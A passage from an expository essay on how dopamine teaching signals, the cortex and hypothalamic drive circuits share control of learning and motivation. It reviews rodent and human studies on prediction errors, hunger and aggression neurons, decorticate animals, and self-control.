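which is slightly negative whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. During steady stimulation, dopamine did settle below its starting level, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger. From this the researchers estimated that $\gamma$ was 0.53 per second, which would make a reward worth about half as much for each second of delay. They suggest that the balance between excitation and inhibition in this circuit could help to explain why some individuals are more impatient than others, although they haven't tested this.

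The subtraction seems to be hardwired, but the values still have to be learned. In another experiment, Campbell and colleagues paired an odour not with water but with artificial stimulation of dopamine fibres in the accumbens. Over many sessions, the D1 cells responded more to that odour. The dopamine cells also began responding to it, and their activity dipped when the stimulation didn't come. So the loop can acquire a value and use it. But these dopamine responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water, which suggests that natural learning involves something more.

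Kauê Costa, a psychologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who was not involved in the work, told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that the finding means reward learning doesn't necessarily need higher-order computation. He also noted that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed. The computational neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw pointed out that how the brain determines what a reward is worth is still unexplained. In the odour experiment, the researchers provided the reward by stimulating dopamine fibres, so the result can't show where $r$ normally comes from. Byrnes considers $r$ the most important term because the hypothalamus and brainstem would influence it.

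The result fits Byrnes's model fairly well, since he places the striatum on the learning side of the brain. It fits less well with the idea that the cortex must calculate values and send them to the midbrain. But striatal cells can attach a value to a situation only if they receive signals that distinguish it from others, and many of those signals come from the cortex.

### What the cortex adds

The orbitofrontal cortex, the area above the eyes, is a natural place to look for expected values. According to *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors*, cells there fire in anticipation of rewards, and structures that calculate errors could use these predictions. If the predictions were simply the $V$ in the formula, damage to the area should make dopamine cells respond to every reward as if it were unexpected.

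Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory tested this in rats that smelled an odour and then went to one of two wells for sugar water. One odour meant that only the left well would deliver it, another meant only the right would, and a third meant the rat could choose either. The researchers occasionally changed how long each well took to deliver the sugar water or how much it provided. They had damaged the orbitofrontal cortex in one hemisphere and recorded dopamine cells on that side. Because the other hemisphere was intact, the rats still chose normally, so any change in the recordings was unlikely to come from a change in behaviour.

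The damage weakened the error signals but did not remove all expected value from them. Bursts to new rewards were smaller than normal and hardly faded as the rewards became familiar, and no dopamine cell's firing dipped significantly when an expected reward was missing. Yet the cells still responded more to an odour that signalled a good reward than to one that signalled a poor one. When the odour left the choice open, dopamine activity in healthy rats rose further if the rat was about to choose the better well, but in the damaged rats it did not reflect the coming choice.

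So the cortex seems to provide information about which situation the rat is in, including what the rat is about to do. Suppose the good well gives a reward of 1 and the bad well gives 0. A circuit that can't tell the two situations apart will learn a value of 0.5 for both, and the reward at the good well will keep producing an error of 0.5 however long the rat trains. The striatum could therefore store values reliably and still have the wrong ones, because it would be storing them for the wrong situations.

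In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in rats with damage to the hippocampus, which anatomists class as an older and simpler kind of cortex. They conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies information about the current trial, while the hippocampus helps the rat infer, without any cue, which stretch of the session it is in and therefore which well is currently the good one.

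The two kinds of damage also had different effects in a task where researchers changed either the number of drops or their flavour. According to *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, hippocampal damage abolished the error signals for both kinds of change. Orbitofrontal damage had a much subtler effect on the signals for the number of drops, and it made the signals for a new flavour persist. In healthy rats, dopamine cells fired when the flavour changed, even though neither flavour was worth more than the other. This is awkward for the basic theory, because the error in predicted reward should have been zero.

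### Errors that depend on beliefs

Healthy animals also have to interpret their situation, and their dopamine responses change with the interpretation. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018) trained mice on a task with two hidden states, one with small rewards and one with large rewards, and occasionally gave them intermediate rewards. Dopamine responses did not always increase with reward size.

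This makes sense if the mice were working out which state they were in. In an invented example, the small reward is 1 and the large reward is 10. A mouse that has just received 4 might be 90% sure it is in the small state, so it expects 1.9 next time, and another 4 gives an error of +2.1. A mouse that has just received 7 might be 90% sure it is in the large state, so it expects 9.1, and another 7 gives an error of −2.1, even though 7 is the larger reward. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports similar evidence from mice choosing between two options. Models that updated probabilities for a hidden state fitted both the choices and the dopamine better than models that didn't.

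In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with extra rewards. Thirsty mice learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time. One group then began to receive extra water without warning, and another received the same amount after a different odour. Odour A still led to water 75% of the time in both groups. But when the extra water came without warning, mice licked less in response to odour A and their dopamine response to it fell. When the extra water had its own odour, licking stayed the same and the dopamine response fell much less.

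If odour A has a value of 0.7 and the wait before it has a value of 0, the odour produces an error of 0.7. If water can arrive at any moment, the wait has a value too, perhaps 0.3, and the error falls to 0.4. When another odour always announces the extra water, a mouse that smells nothing can tell that water isn't about to come, so the wait is worth less and the error falls less. This explanation depends on how the mouse divides up time. Qian and colleagues found that a model with a perfect clock wrongly predicts the same fall in both groups, because the time to the next reward is the same for both.

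They did not locate the brain region that represents the wait. The damage experiments suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus contribute, but those experiments used different tasks, in rats. Even so, the cortex probably influences the teaching signal a good deal by representing the situation, whether or not it calculates any values.

### Values from a plan

The cortex would have a more direct influence if it could work out a value by planning and send it to the dopamine cells. Theorists have recently proposed a model of this kind to explain a 2013 finding that dopamine in the accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Under the basic theory this shouldn't happen, because after enough practice no step towards the reward is surprising.

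The model has two estimates of value. The striatum stores one, $V_s$, and learns it slowly from errors. The frontal cortex infers the other, $V_p$, from a map of the surroundings and a memory of what the goal paid last time. Both contribute to the new estimate that learning aims at, but only the stored value counts as the old prediction:

$\delta = r + \gamma\,[\,k\,V_p(\text{next}) + (1-k)\,V_s(\text{next})\,] - V_s(\text{now})$

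The number $k$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the plan. The old prediction leaves out the planned value because the error is meant to correct what the striatum has stored. In simulations, this arrangement learned faster than ordinary temporal difference learning, but including the planned value in the old prediction as well slowed learning.

Suppose a mouse has found a reward of 1 at the end of a corridor and knows how far away it is, but its striatum hasn't stored any values yet. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $k$ at 0.5, its last three moves before the reward produce errors of about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45, which rise because the planned value rises near the goal. As the stored values approach the planned ones, the rise should disappear. In mice that run between the same rewards for long enough, the climb in dopamine fades, and it returns when the rewards move. A single reward or disappointment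 at a goal also changes the climb on the next visit, even if the animal arrives by another route. This is hard to explain if the animal only updates the values of places it has just passed through.

But a climb in dopamine doesn't prove that the brain is planning. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the ordinary theory also predicts a climb if value increases more and more steeply close to the goal. Another assumption of the planning model is that direct connections from the frontal cortex to the dopamine cells carry the inferred values. If they do, silencing them just after an animal has learned where a reward is should flatten the climb without changing the response to unexpected juice.

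If the model is right, the weight $k$ partly measures how much control the cortex has. Imagine that the plan persistently says 2 when the reward is really 1, and let $\gamma$ be 1. At the last step before the reward, the stored value still settles at 1, because the real reward corrects it. One step earlier it settles at

$V_s = k \times 2 + (1-k) \times 1 = 1 + k$

With $k$ at 0.5, the striatum would store a value of 1.5 for as long as the plan stayed wrong. In the proposed model, the plan doesn't stay wrong for long because its estimate of the goal's worth also comes from past rewards. The cortex would spread information about rewards faster than the striatum could alone, without determining what counts as rewarding.

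### A signal to look back

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that a dopamine burst marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back and identify its cause, rather than carrying a prediction error. Suppose a light comes on before every drop of juice, but only one light in four is followed by juice. The probability that juice follows a light is 0.25, while the probability that a light preceded the juice is 1. In their model, called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), animals learn the second probability first.

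The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* reports that ANCCR predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in all 11 of the group's tests. For example, the classic model predicts that the dopamine response will shrink when a mouse repeatedly receives sugar at unpredictable times, but the response grew. Namboodiri also argues that the classic model requires an animal to remember too much, because the brain would have to track the time since every cue that might turn out to matter.

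The replies come mostly from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, where Campbell and Qian also did their work. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes an experiment in which mice ran towards a reward in virtual reality and the researchers suddenly moved them closer or further away. Dopamine jumped after a forward move and fell after a backward one, as expected if it tracks changes in value. The laboratory's simulation of the experiment with ANCCR did not produce this pattern. ANCCR also does not account well for missing rewards. When a reward fails to arrive, dopamine dips more if the reward had a 90% chance of coming than if it had a 10% chance, which follows directly from $\delta = 0 - V$.

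Qian's experiment is a more direct test, because mice in both groups received half of their water after odour A. Working backwards from the water to its cause therefore gives the same result for both groups, but their dopamine responses differed.

Both sides have reasonable objections. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Foundation, told The Transmitter that most of Jeong's data fit some version of the prediction-error theory, so the experiments rule out one version of the theory, not all of them. Namboodiri agrees but replies that no single version explains everything, and that a theory with enough freedom in its inputs could fit any data. That freedom lies mainly in how researchers divide a task into situations. Qian and colleagues partly answer this objection. They trained recurrent neural networks on the task, and the networks developed divisions similar to those in their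 best hand-built model. This shows that the divisions can be learned, which makes them less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that mice use them.

### Fewer rewards, more learning from each

Namboodiri's group has since found a result that the classic theory did not predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played mice a short tone followed by a drop of sugar water. Some mice waited about one minute between trials and others about ten. The first group needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation and the second needed only 8.8, so both groups took roughly an hour and a half to learn. The dopamine response to the tone showed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

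In terms of the update rule, the learning rate $\alpha$ seems to grow in proportion to the interval $I$ between rewards. If $\alpha = cI$ for some constant $c$, and a session of length $T$ contains $T/I$ rewards, then the total amount of learning is roughly

$\dfrac{T}{I} \times cI = cT$

The number of rewards cancels out. Giving the mice ten times as many rewards in the same time gained them nothing.

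Burke and colleagues argue that retrospective learning explains the rule naturally. Temporal difference learning is compatible with the rule but doesn't predict it, because it treats $\alpha$ as a free parameter. A defender could keep the error $\delta$ as it is and add a mechanism that sets $\alpha$ from the time between rewards. That would fit the result, but it would be another adjustment of the kind Namboodiri objects to. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* takes a third approach, which doesn't use trials. It treats a tone as informative to the extent that the tone changes the rate of reward an animal can expect.

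This result matters less for the question of control than for the theory of learning. It concerns how strongly each reward affects learning, and it is compatible with more than one source for the expected value.

### Dopamine as a learning rate, and errors without reward

Luke Coddington and Joshua Dudman, at the Janelia Research Campus, found that mice kept releasing a good deal of dopamine in response to rewards they had learned to predict, when $\delta$ should have been close to zero. In a model they published in 2023, dopamine sets how much an animal changes its behaviour after an experience, so it acts more like $\alpha$ than $\delta$. Dudman compares this to steering a boat, where large corrections help at first but make the boat overshoot once it is nearly on course.

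A learning rate determines the size of a change but not its direction, so other signals would have to determine whether the animal does more or less of something. Dopamine would then have much less control over what the animal learns. The theory doesn't easily explain the experiments in which inhibiting dopamine cells acts like a disappointment, because a learning rate can't fall below zero. Paton thinks both ideas could be right in different parts of the brain.

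Some dopamine cells seem to have little to do with reward. In 2019 Daw, Ilana Witten and colleagues reported that different dopamine cells responded to visual cues, movements or other features of a virtual maze. They have since proposed that each cell computes a prediction error from the limited inputs it receives, and that the familiar signal emerges from the whole population. In the tail of the striatum, its rear end, one group found dopamine responses to threats, and another found what it calls action prediction errors.

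An action prediction error is the difference between what an animal does and what it usually does in that situation. If $a$ is 1 when the animal takes an action and 0 when it doesn't, and $\hat{a}$ is how strongly the situation already predicts the action, the error is

$\delta_a = a - \hat{a}$

The formula contains no reward or value. A mouse that turned left at a tone for the first time would produce an error of 1, and one that always turned left would produce almost no error. The signal would strengthen whatever the animal repeats, whether or not it is still worth doing. Innate rewards would affect what the signal teaches only indirectly, by influencing which actions the animal first chose. If the cortex chose them, it would in effect be using dopamine to train the striatum to take over. This would fit findings from Ölveczky's laboratory that rats needed their motor cortex to learn a lever-pressing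 routine but not to perform it, although the experiments did not test dopamine's role.

### Acting now and learning for later

All these theories concern dopamine's role in learning, but dopamine also affects what an animal does at the moment. Thirsty mice, for example, lick when they smell an odour that predicts water. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data and compared models. Their results fit a model in which a burst of dopamine teaches the odour's value and also directly increases licking. They found that the usual assumption, that mice lick because the odour has a high value and dopamine influences licking only by having taught that value on earlier trials, isn't enough to explain the behaviour.

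In a simple version, the amount of licking $L$ would be

$L = aV + b\,\delta$

where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two influences. If $b$ is 0, an extra burst changes nothing until the next trial. If $b$ is positive, the mouse licks more straight away, before it could have learned anything. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could add a burst to a single trial, then look at licking on that trial and on a later trial without stimulation.

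The direct effect can't be the whole cause of licking. In Burke's experiment, the dopamine response to the tone appeared before the mice began to lick, 59 trials earlier in the group with short waits and 5 trials earlier in the group with long ones. In Campbell's, dopamine cells came to respond to an odour even in some mice whose movements didn't detectably change. A dopamine burst therefore seems to amplify a response that other circuits have already prepared, much as activity in the pallidum affected how quickly Thura's monkeys committed to a choice without favouring left or right. In this sense, the burst releases an action by energising it. Like the teaching signal, this effect would depend on expectations, so a change in the cortex's interpretation of the situation could alter an animal's vigour within a fraction of a second.

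### How much control is left

All of these theories treat dopamine as a teaching signal, but they differ on what it teaches and what the rest of the brain has to provide.

| What a burst of dopamine carries | What it teaches | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A reward prediction error | Which situations and actions lead to reward | The reward, the expected value and a description of the situation |
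| A signal to look back | Which earlier events to connect with this one | A memory of those events, and a way to tell which events matter |
| A learning rate | How much to change after an experience | The direction of the change |
| An action prediction error | Which actions to repeat in a situation | The original choice of action |

The first row has the best support for dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and the last may well be true of the tail of the striatum. If the first row is right, the midbrain is more a place where the brain compares a reward with a learned expectation than an independent source of teaching signals. Innate circuits could still have great influence through $r$, because learning corrects wrong expectations but not the reward function. The experiments on expected value don't measure that influence.

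Dopamine is a poor candidate for the other two kinds of control. It can't instruct, since one number broadcast to millions of cells doesn't specify a movement. The signal is also the same for apple and juice, so it can't by itself explain why a hungry animal wants the apple and a thirsty animal wants the juice. Some other system, probably including the hypothalamus, has to change what each reward is worth.

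Researchers could measure how much the cortex contributes to the dopamine signal's values by silencing its input to the dopamine system for several days while an animal keeps visiting the same rewards. If dopamine responses to the cues for those rewards changed at first and then returned to their old levels, the cortex would mainly be speeding up learning. If the responses settled at new levels while the response to unexpected juice stayed the same, the cortex would be helping to determine what the striatum learns to value.

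## Can the cortex overrule innate drives?

People diet, take vows of celibacy and occasionally starve to death for a cause. If a goal in the cortex can override hunger for weeks, hunger does not seem to control behavior. But experimenters can make a well-fed mouse eat, or a calm one attack, by activating a small group of cells in its hypothalamus. Defenders of subcortical control also argue that anyone who resists one drive, as a hunger striker does, is serving another, such as the need for approval. This argument explains something only if evidence could count against it.

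### Cells that make a fed mouse eat

The AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus could explain why a hungry animal wants food in particular, which the dopamine signal can't explain. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that mice ate voraciously within minutes when light activated only 800 of these cells. The effect grew with the number of cells and the length of the stimulation. The mice needed no training, and they ate rather than drank.

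In *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011) gave AgRP neurons a receptor for a designer drug, so one injection could activate them for hours. The mice had as much food as they wanted, and it was daytime, when mice normally eat little. In the first half hour after the injection, they ate nearly four times as much as control mice. With two injections a day, they gained 4.6 grams in five days, mostly fat. When the injections stopped, they ate less than usual and were back to their old weight five days later.

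The mice would also work for food. The first pellet took one nose poke into a hole, the next took four and the one after that took seven. Fed mice with active AgRP neurons kept going about as long as mice that had gone a day without food. If there was no food in the cage, the mice with active neurons dug and searched for hours, often where the food usually was. The same signal led to chewing, poking or digging, depending on what might produce food, so the cells motivate the mouse to get food without specifying a movement.

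AgRP neurons go quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, or notices a cue it has learned to associate with food, often before the first bite. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, therefore activated the cells before a meal and stopped when the food arrived. One minute of stimulation raised the amount eaten from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect levelled off after about half an hour of stimulation, and most of it survived a half-hour wait before the meal. The hunger signal apparently builds up somewhere downstream, so a learned cue can silence the hunger cells without cancelling the hunger they have already caused.

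It is less clear how much AgRP neurons drive learning. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, fed mice ate more in a particular place while a drug activated these neurons. When they returned without the drug, they ate no more there than control mice. But Chen and colleagues found that stimulating the neurons before meals could give mice a lasting appetite for a particular food, so they may drive some learning.

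Adult mice that lose their AgRP neurons stop eating and can starve, according to *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance*. Krashes and colleagues point out that newborn mice that lose the same cells are hardly affected. A developing brain can evidently develop another way to make the animal eat.

### Cells that make a mouse attack

Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011), in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, used light to activate cells in the lower outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males. With the light on, 11 of 16 males attacked them within 4 to 5 seconds. Two of eight attacked an inflated rubber glove, and six attacked it when the experimenters moved it.

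When the mouse was alone, the light had little effect apart from some extra exploring. An attack needed a target, and other parts of the brain had to locate it and direct the bites. Like the hunger cells, these cells seem to supply a motive, and it is strong enough to make a mouse attack a glove. They also matter for natural fights. When Lin and colleagues made the cells harder to activate in 33 males, a quarter of the animals started no fights, and the group as a whole took longer to attack and fought for less time. The mice's coordination was normal, and their aggression came back within eight days.

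The same experiments include one of the clearest cases of an animal resisting a drive. Before a male mounted a female, the light made him attack her in more than 80% of trials. During copulation, the same light often had no effect, and it took four times the intensity to make five of seven males attack. After ejaculation, the original intensity worked as well as before. Many of the cells that fire when a male meets a rival are less active than usual when he meets a female, which may explain why he is harder to provoke. Lin and colleagues could not tell whether this suppression begins in the hypothalamus or elsewhere.

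### Animals without a cortex

If the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the basic drives, an animal should keep those drives after losing its cortex, and rats largely do. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews experiments in which surgeons removed rats' cortex. After recovering, the rats groomed, played, swam, climbed, ate and defended themselves. Both sexes could mate, and females that had lost their cortex soon after birth could raise pups. *Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy* (Bjursten, Norrsell and Norrsell) reports that cats also ate, groomed, mated and cared for their young adequately, and that two of them learned to tell visual patterns apart in a maze.

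The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp asked sixteen graduate students to watch a normal rat and a rat without a cortex for half an hour and say which was which. *Affect before diagnosis* reports that twelve chose wrong, because the rat without a cortex seemed livelier and more curious. Such rats can also learn. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* reports that rats missing 98.8% of their neocortex, the main part of the cortex, completed the first stage of training on a food task in as many trials as intact rats.

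Their deficits are harder to see in half an hour. According to *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, they no longer hoard food, are worse mothers, and can't reason abstractly about places. They quickly learn to avoid an object that gives shocks but, unlike normal rats, don't bury it in sawdust, perhaps because they have trouble with the movements. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* adds that they often do ordinary things at the wrong time or in the wrong place. The loss of hoarding suggests that the cortex may help rats prepare for hunger they don't yet feel.

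Merker goes further, arguing that the cortex is only one of many systems competing for control in the upper brainstem, and that the brainstem comes close to making the final decision. But animals' ability to function without a cortex doesn't show that the cortex had no control before it was removed. The animals also keep their basal ganglia, and those operated on in infancy have had time to adapt.

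Rats are a poor guide to people here, too. Adults with massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually enter a vegetative state. Children born without a cortex are a partial exception. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites Merker's observation that they smile, laugh, fuss and cry when these reactions make sense. Simple likes and dislikes may therefore survive in humans without a cortex, but nobody has seen such a child pursue a complicated goal.

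### How need changes reward

A full stomach can make a favourite meal unpleasant. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a simple rule that explains this. They describe the body by a list of variables, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point. The drive $D$ measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

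$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$

Here $h_i$ is the current level of one variable, $h_i^*$ is its set point, $H$ stands for the whole list of current levels, and $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive grows. If a meal changes the body by $K$, its reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$

For example, let $n$ be 4 and $m$ be 2. With only one variable, the drive is then the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose a meal adds 4 units of energy.

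| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units too low | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 units too low | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| At the set point | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The meal is the same in every row, but it is twice as rewarding to the hungriest animal as to the moderately hungry one, and it is punishing to the full one. The rule also explains why thirst can reduce appetite. If the hungriest animal is also 6 units short of water, the meal lowers its total drive only from about 51 to 36, so the reward is about 15 instead of 32.

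Food takes time to reach the blood, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates $K$, how much good the food will do, from its taste and feel in the mouth. If the estimate is too high, the animal may overeat.

They also prove that, as long as an animal discounts future rewards, collecting as much reward as possible is equivalent to keeping the body as close as possible to its set points over time. Some acts of self-control therefore serve the drive they seem to overrule. A family that goes hungry in March to save its seed corn, for example, does so to prevent worse hunger in the autumn.

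Animals do something similar when they correct a disturbance before it happens. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and animals that repeatedly receive it after the same cue gradually learn to counteract the cooling. In one experiment, researchers gave the cue but no alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

Krashes and colleagues think their mice's return to normal weight strongly supports a set point, but Wilson and Prescott's balance points could produce the same result. The equation may therefore describe animals' behavior even if their brains don't store a set point.

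Innate circuits could also influence the reward term, $r$, in the model's dopamine signal. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* notes that AgRP neurons influence dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens through a chain of connections. Hunger could change the signal there by changing $r$, even if what the animal knows about food stays the same.

### When a repulsive cue becomes attractive

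*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested how quickly a bodily need can change the meaning of a learned cue. A metal lever slid into a rat's cage just before the rat received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deprive the rats of sodium, which they had never experienced before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and gnawed it, even though they had not yet tasted the salt water while sodium-deprived.

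An animal that only stored a value for each cue couldn't do this. If experience had given the lever a value of −1, the value would stay at −1 until the rat tasted the salt again and found it good. When the lever appeared, the rat's brain must have combined what the lever predicted with what the body needed. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* extends Keramati and Gutkin's model by letting the state of the body change how much a learned value counts.

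This is probably the best evidence that innate drives have motivating control over learned behaviour. The rats knew the same thing about the lever on both days, and a change in their bodies turned avoidance into approach. Byrnes's theory can explain this. A learned predictor would forecast the taste of salt when the lever appeared, and the hypothalamus would treat that forecast as good or bad depending on the level of sodium. But the orbitofrontal cortex also became more active in the salt-deprived rats, along with the midbrain and the accumbens, so the experiment doesn't show where the brain combines the forecast with the need.

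It also gave the rats no reason to resist. To find out whether a goal can override a need, we have to look at people who have a reason to resist.

### People who refuse food

In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland died on hunger strike after 46 to 73 days without food. They could have eaten at any time. Their deaths show that a goal can stop a person from eating at all, even when the need for food is extreme. Some people also keep vows of celibacy for life, although many of them still feel sexual desire.

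Dieting tends to be less successful. Most people who lose a lot of weight by dieting regain much of it within a few years. Their bodies respond to the loss by increasing hunger, which they have to resist at every meal, and giving in at only some meals can be enough to regain the weight. Drugs such as semaglutide, which researchers have also tried against addiction, make dieting easier by reducing appetite, without changing the dieter's goal. So a person can stop an action without weakening the drive behind it, but the effort may be harder to sustain over years than over weeks.

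Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) looked for the brain activity behind such refusals in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*. They asked dieters to rate foods for taste and healthiness, then scanned their brains while they made real choices about what to eat. Some dieters regularly turned down food they found tasty but unhealthy, and others mostly did not.

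In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low down near the midline, rose with the value that a person's choices placed on a food. But in the group with more self-control, this activity reflected both taste and health, while in the other group it reflected only taste. A simple way to write the difference is

$v = w_t \times \text{taste} + w_h \times \text{health}$

where $w_t$ and $w_h$ are the weights that a person gives to the two ratings. Suppose a chocolate bar scores 2 for taste and −2 for health, and $w_t$ is 1. A dieter whose $w_h$ is 0 gives the bar a value of 2 and eats it. With $w_h$ at 1.5, the value is −1 and the dieter refuses.

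When people used self-control, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex became more active, and its activity correlated with that of the ventromedial area, which is lower and closer to the midline. Hare and colleagues propose that the dorsolateral area adjusts a food's value by making health count for more. This resembles Miller and Cohen's model, in which a goal gives extra support to a pathway that would otherwise lose to a competing one.

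However, Hare and colleagues measured a relationship between activity in two parts of the cortex. Their results suggest that one part influences the other, but provide little evidence about whether either affects the hypothalamus. The scans also can't establish cause and effect. And a dieter who turns down a snack is under far less pressure to eat than someone who hasn't eaten for a month.

### Restraint and encouragement from the cortex

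Animal experiments give better evidence that the cortex affects innate behaviour. In the early twentieth century, Robert Woodworth and Charles Sherrington removed the cortex of cats while studying pain, and the cats bared their teeth, growled and hissed. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, the two researchers thought they had freed a reflex from higher control. Later experiments confirmed that cats without a cortex can fly into a rage at touches a normal cat would barely notice. Damage to the human cortex also often makes people more emotional. The intact cortex therefore probably suppresses some innate reactions.

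Some of the restraint comes from outside the cortex. Neuroscience News' *Origins of "Rage" Identified in Brain* reports that when Lin and colleagues activated the lateral septum, a deep forebrain structure, it most strongly suppressed the hypothalamic cells that were most active during attacks. Cells that normally go quiet during attacks became more active. The septum gets much of its input from the hippocampus, so learned information about a place or a rival could reach the attack cells through it.

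The cortex can also make innate behaviour stronger. Biro and colleagues (2018), in *Task Division within the Prefrontal Cortex*, used light to activate prefrontal fibres where they end in the hypothalamus of male rats facing an intruder. Activating the fibres in one part of the hypothalamus made the rats bite more often, and in another part it made their bites more violent. Some connections from this area of cortex can therefore increase aggression, although researchers had mostly thought that the area restrained it, and overall it may well do so. Unlike brain scans of dieters, the experiment provides direct evidence that signals from the cortex can change how a drive appears in behaviour.

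The cortex does not fully control the hypothalamus. In Lin's experiments, stronger light overcame the suppression of attack during mating. Whether the cortex can restrain a drive may likewise depend on how strong the drive is at that moment.

### Does every override serve another drive?

Someone who agrees with Byrnes can accept all this evidence and reply that the cortex can resist hunger only by triggering another drive. The hunger striker thinks of his comrades, and the thought activates predictors that have learned to forecast approval, attachment or shame. The steering subsystem compares these forecasts with hunger, and they outweigh it. Similarly, a dieter might refuse dessert because she imagines her friends' compliments.

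In many cases, one innate drive, such as the desire for approval, could plausibly be overriding another. Hunger strikers often belong to close-knit groups, and diet clubs use the desire for approval when they weigh members in front of one another. Lin's work on male mice also shows that one innate behaviour can block another without any high-minded goal.

No result could show that this explanation is wrong if the only evidence for a second drive is that the person resisted the first. Chen and Macosko include social approval, bonding, compassion and curiosity among the innate drives, along with hunger and the wish to save energy, so a defender can explain almost any behavior. If the hunger striker eats, the defender can say that hunger was stronger than the desire for approval, and if he doesn't, that it was weaker. If he refuses food in secret, the defender can say that he is imagining approval.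 If he does something that all his friends despise, the defender can say that he is acting out of compassion.

A defender therefore needs evidence of the second drive that doesn't come from the act it is supposed to explain. Some such evidence exists in mice. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, describes how Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic circuits involved in loneliness. Isolation is unpleasant for a mouse and makes it seek company, and when it rejoins other mice it interacts with them more than usual. This establishes a need for company without relying on examples of self-control. Researchers could next offer a hungry mouse a choice between food and a companion, then activate or silence the loneliness circuit. If silencing it sent the mouse to the food, while its hunger and its knowledge of the cage stayed the same, that would show one drive overruling another.

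The best available test in people is probably to predict in advance which dieters will resist hunger, and when. Researchers could measure each dieter's sensitivity to approval with a task unrelated to food. If dieters resist hunger because they want approval, the most sensitive ones should resist best when others are watching, and their advantage should shrink when they are sure that nobody will ever know. A drug that made approval less pleasurable, without affecting appetite or reasoning, should also weaken their resolve.

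The opposite result would be awkward for Byrnes. Suppose dampening the drives for approval and attachment, and the other likely drives, made no difference to a dieter's resolve, but briefly disrupting the prefrontal cortex ended it. The simplest explanation would be that the goal of dieting can prevail without current support from those drives. A defender could still propose an undiscovered drive, but would have to say how to detect it. The general claim that every motive comes from some drive or other is hard to test, and works more as a framework for research than as a hypothesis.

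### Where a goal came from and what keeps it going

A drive that gave rise to a goal may no longer control it. A woman might give up meat at nineteen to please her boyfriend and still not eat it at forty, long after they broke up and she stopped caring what he thinks. The wish to please him explains how her diet began, but it can't be what maintains it now. Her friends' approval or pride in being consistent may have taken over, but that is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

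The salt experiment shows how to test whether a drive is still in control. The researchers changed the rats' need for sodium without changing what they knew, then watched whether their behaviour changed. It changed at once, so the need strongly controlled how the rats responded to the lever. The same test could apply to other goals. If a man joined a choir because he was lonely, and he stops going to rehearsals soon after he makes friends elsewhere, loneliness was still controlling his singing. If he keeps going just as often, loneliness probably wasn't controlling it.

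The result may take time to appear, because a learned predictor changes gradually. With a learning rate of 0.2, an unconfirmed predictor loses a fifth of its remaining strength each time, so after ten occasions it is down to about 11% of its original strength. A goal that depends on such a predictor might survive for a while after the original drive stops supporting it, but it should fade with repetition. If the woman's refusal of meat is as firm after thousands of meals as it was at the start, either something keeps retraining the predictor or her refusal no longer depends on it.

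A third possibility under Byrnes's theory is that the steering subsystem responds to the forecast of approval as it would to approval itself. The forecast would then confirm itself at every meal and never fade, even if nobody had praised her for twenty years. This would explain why some goals last so long, but it weakens the case for subcortical control, because her refusal would depend almost entirely on what she had learned.

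## What addiction shows about the control arrangement

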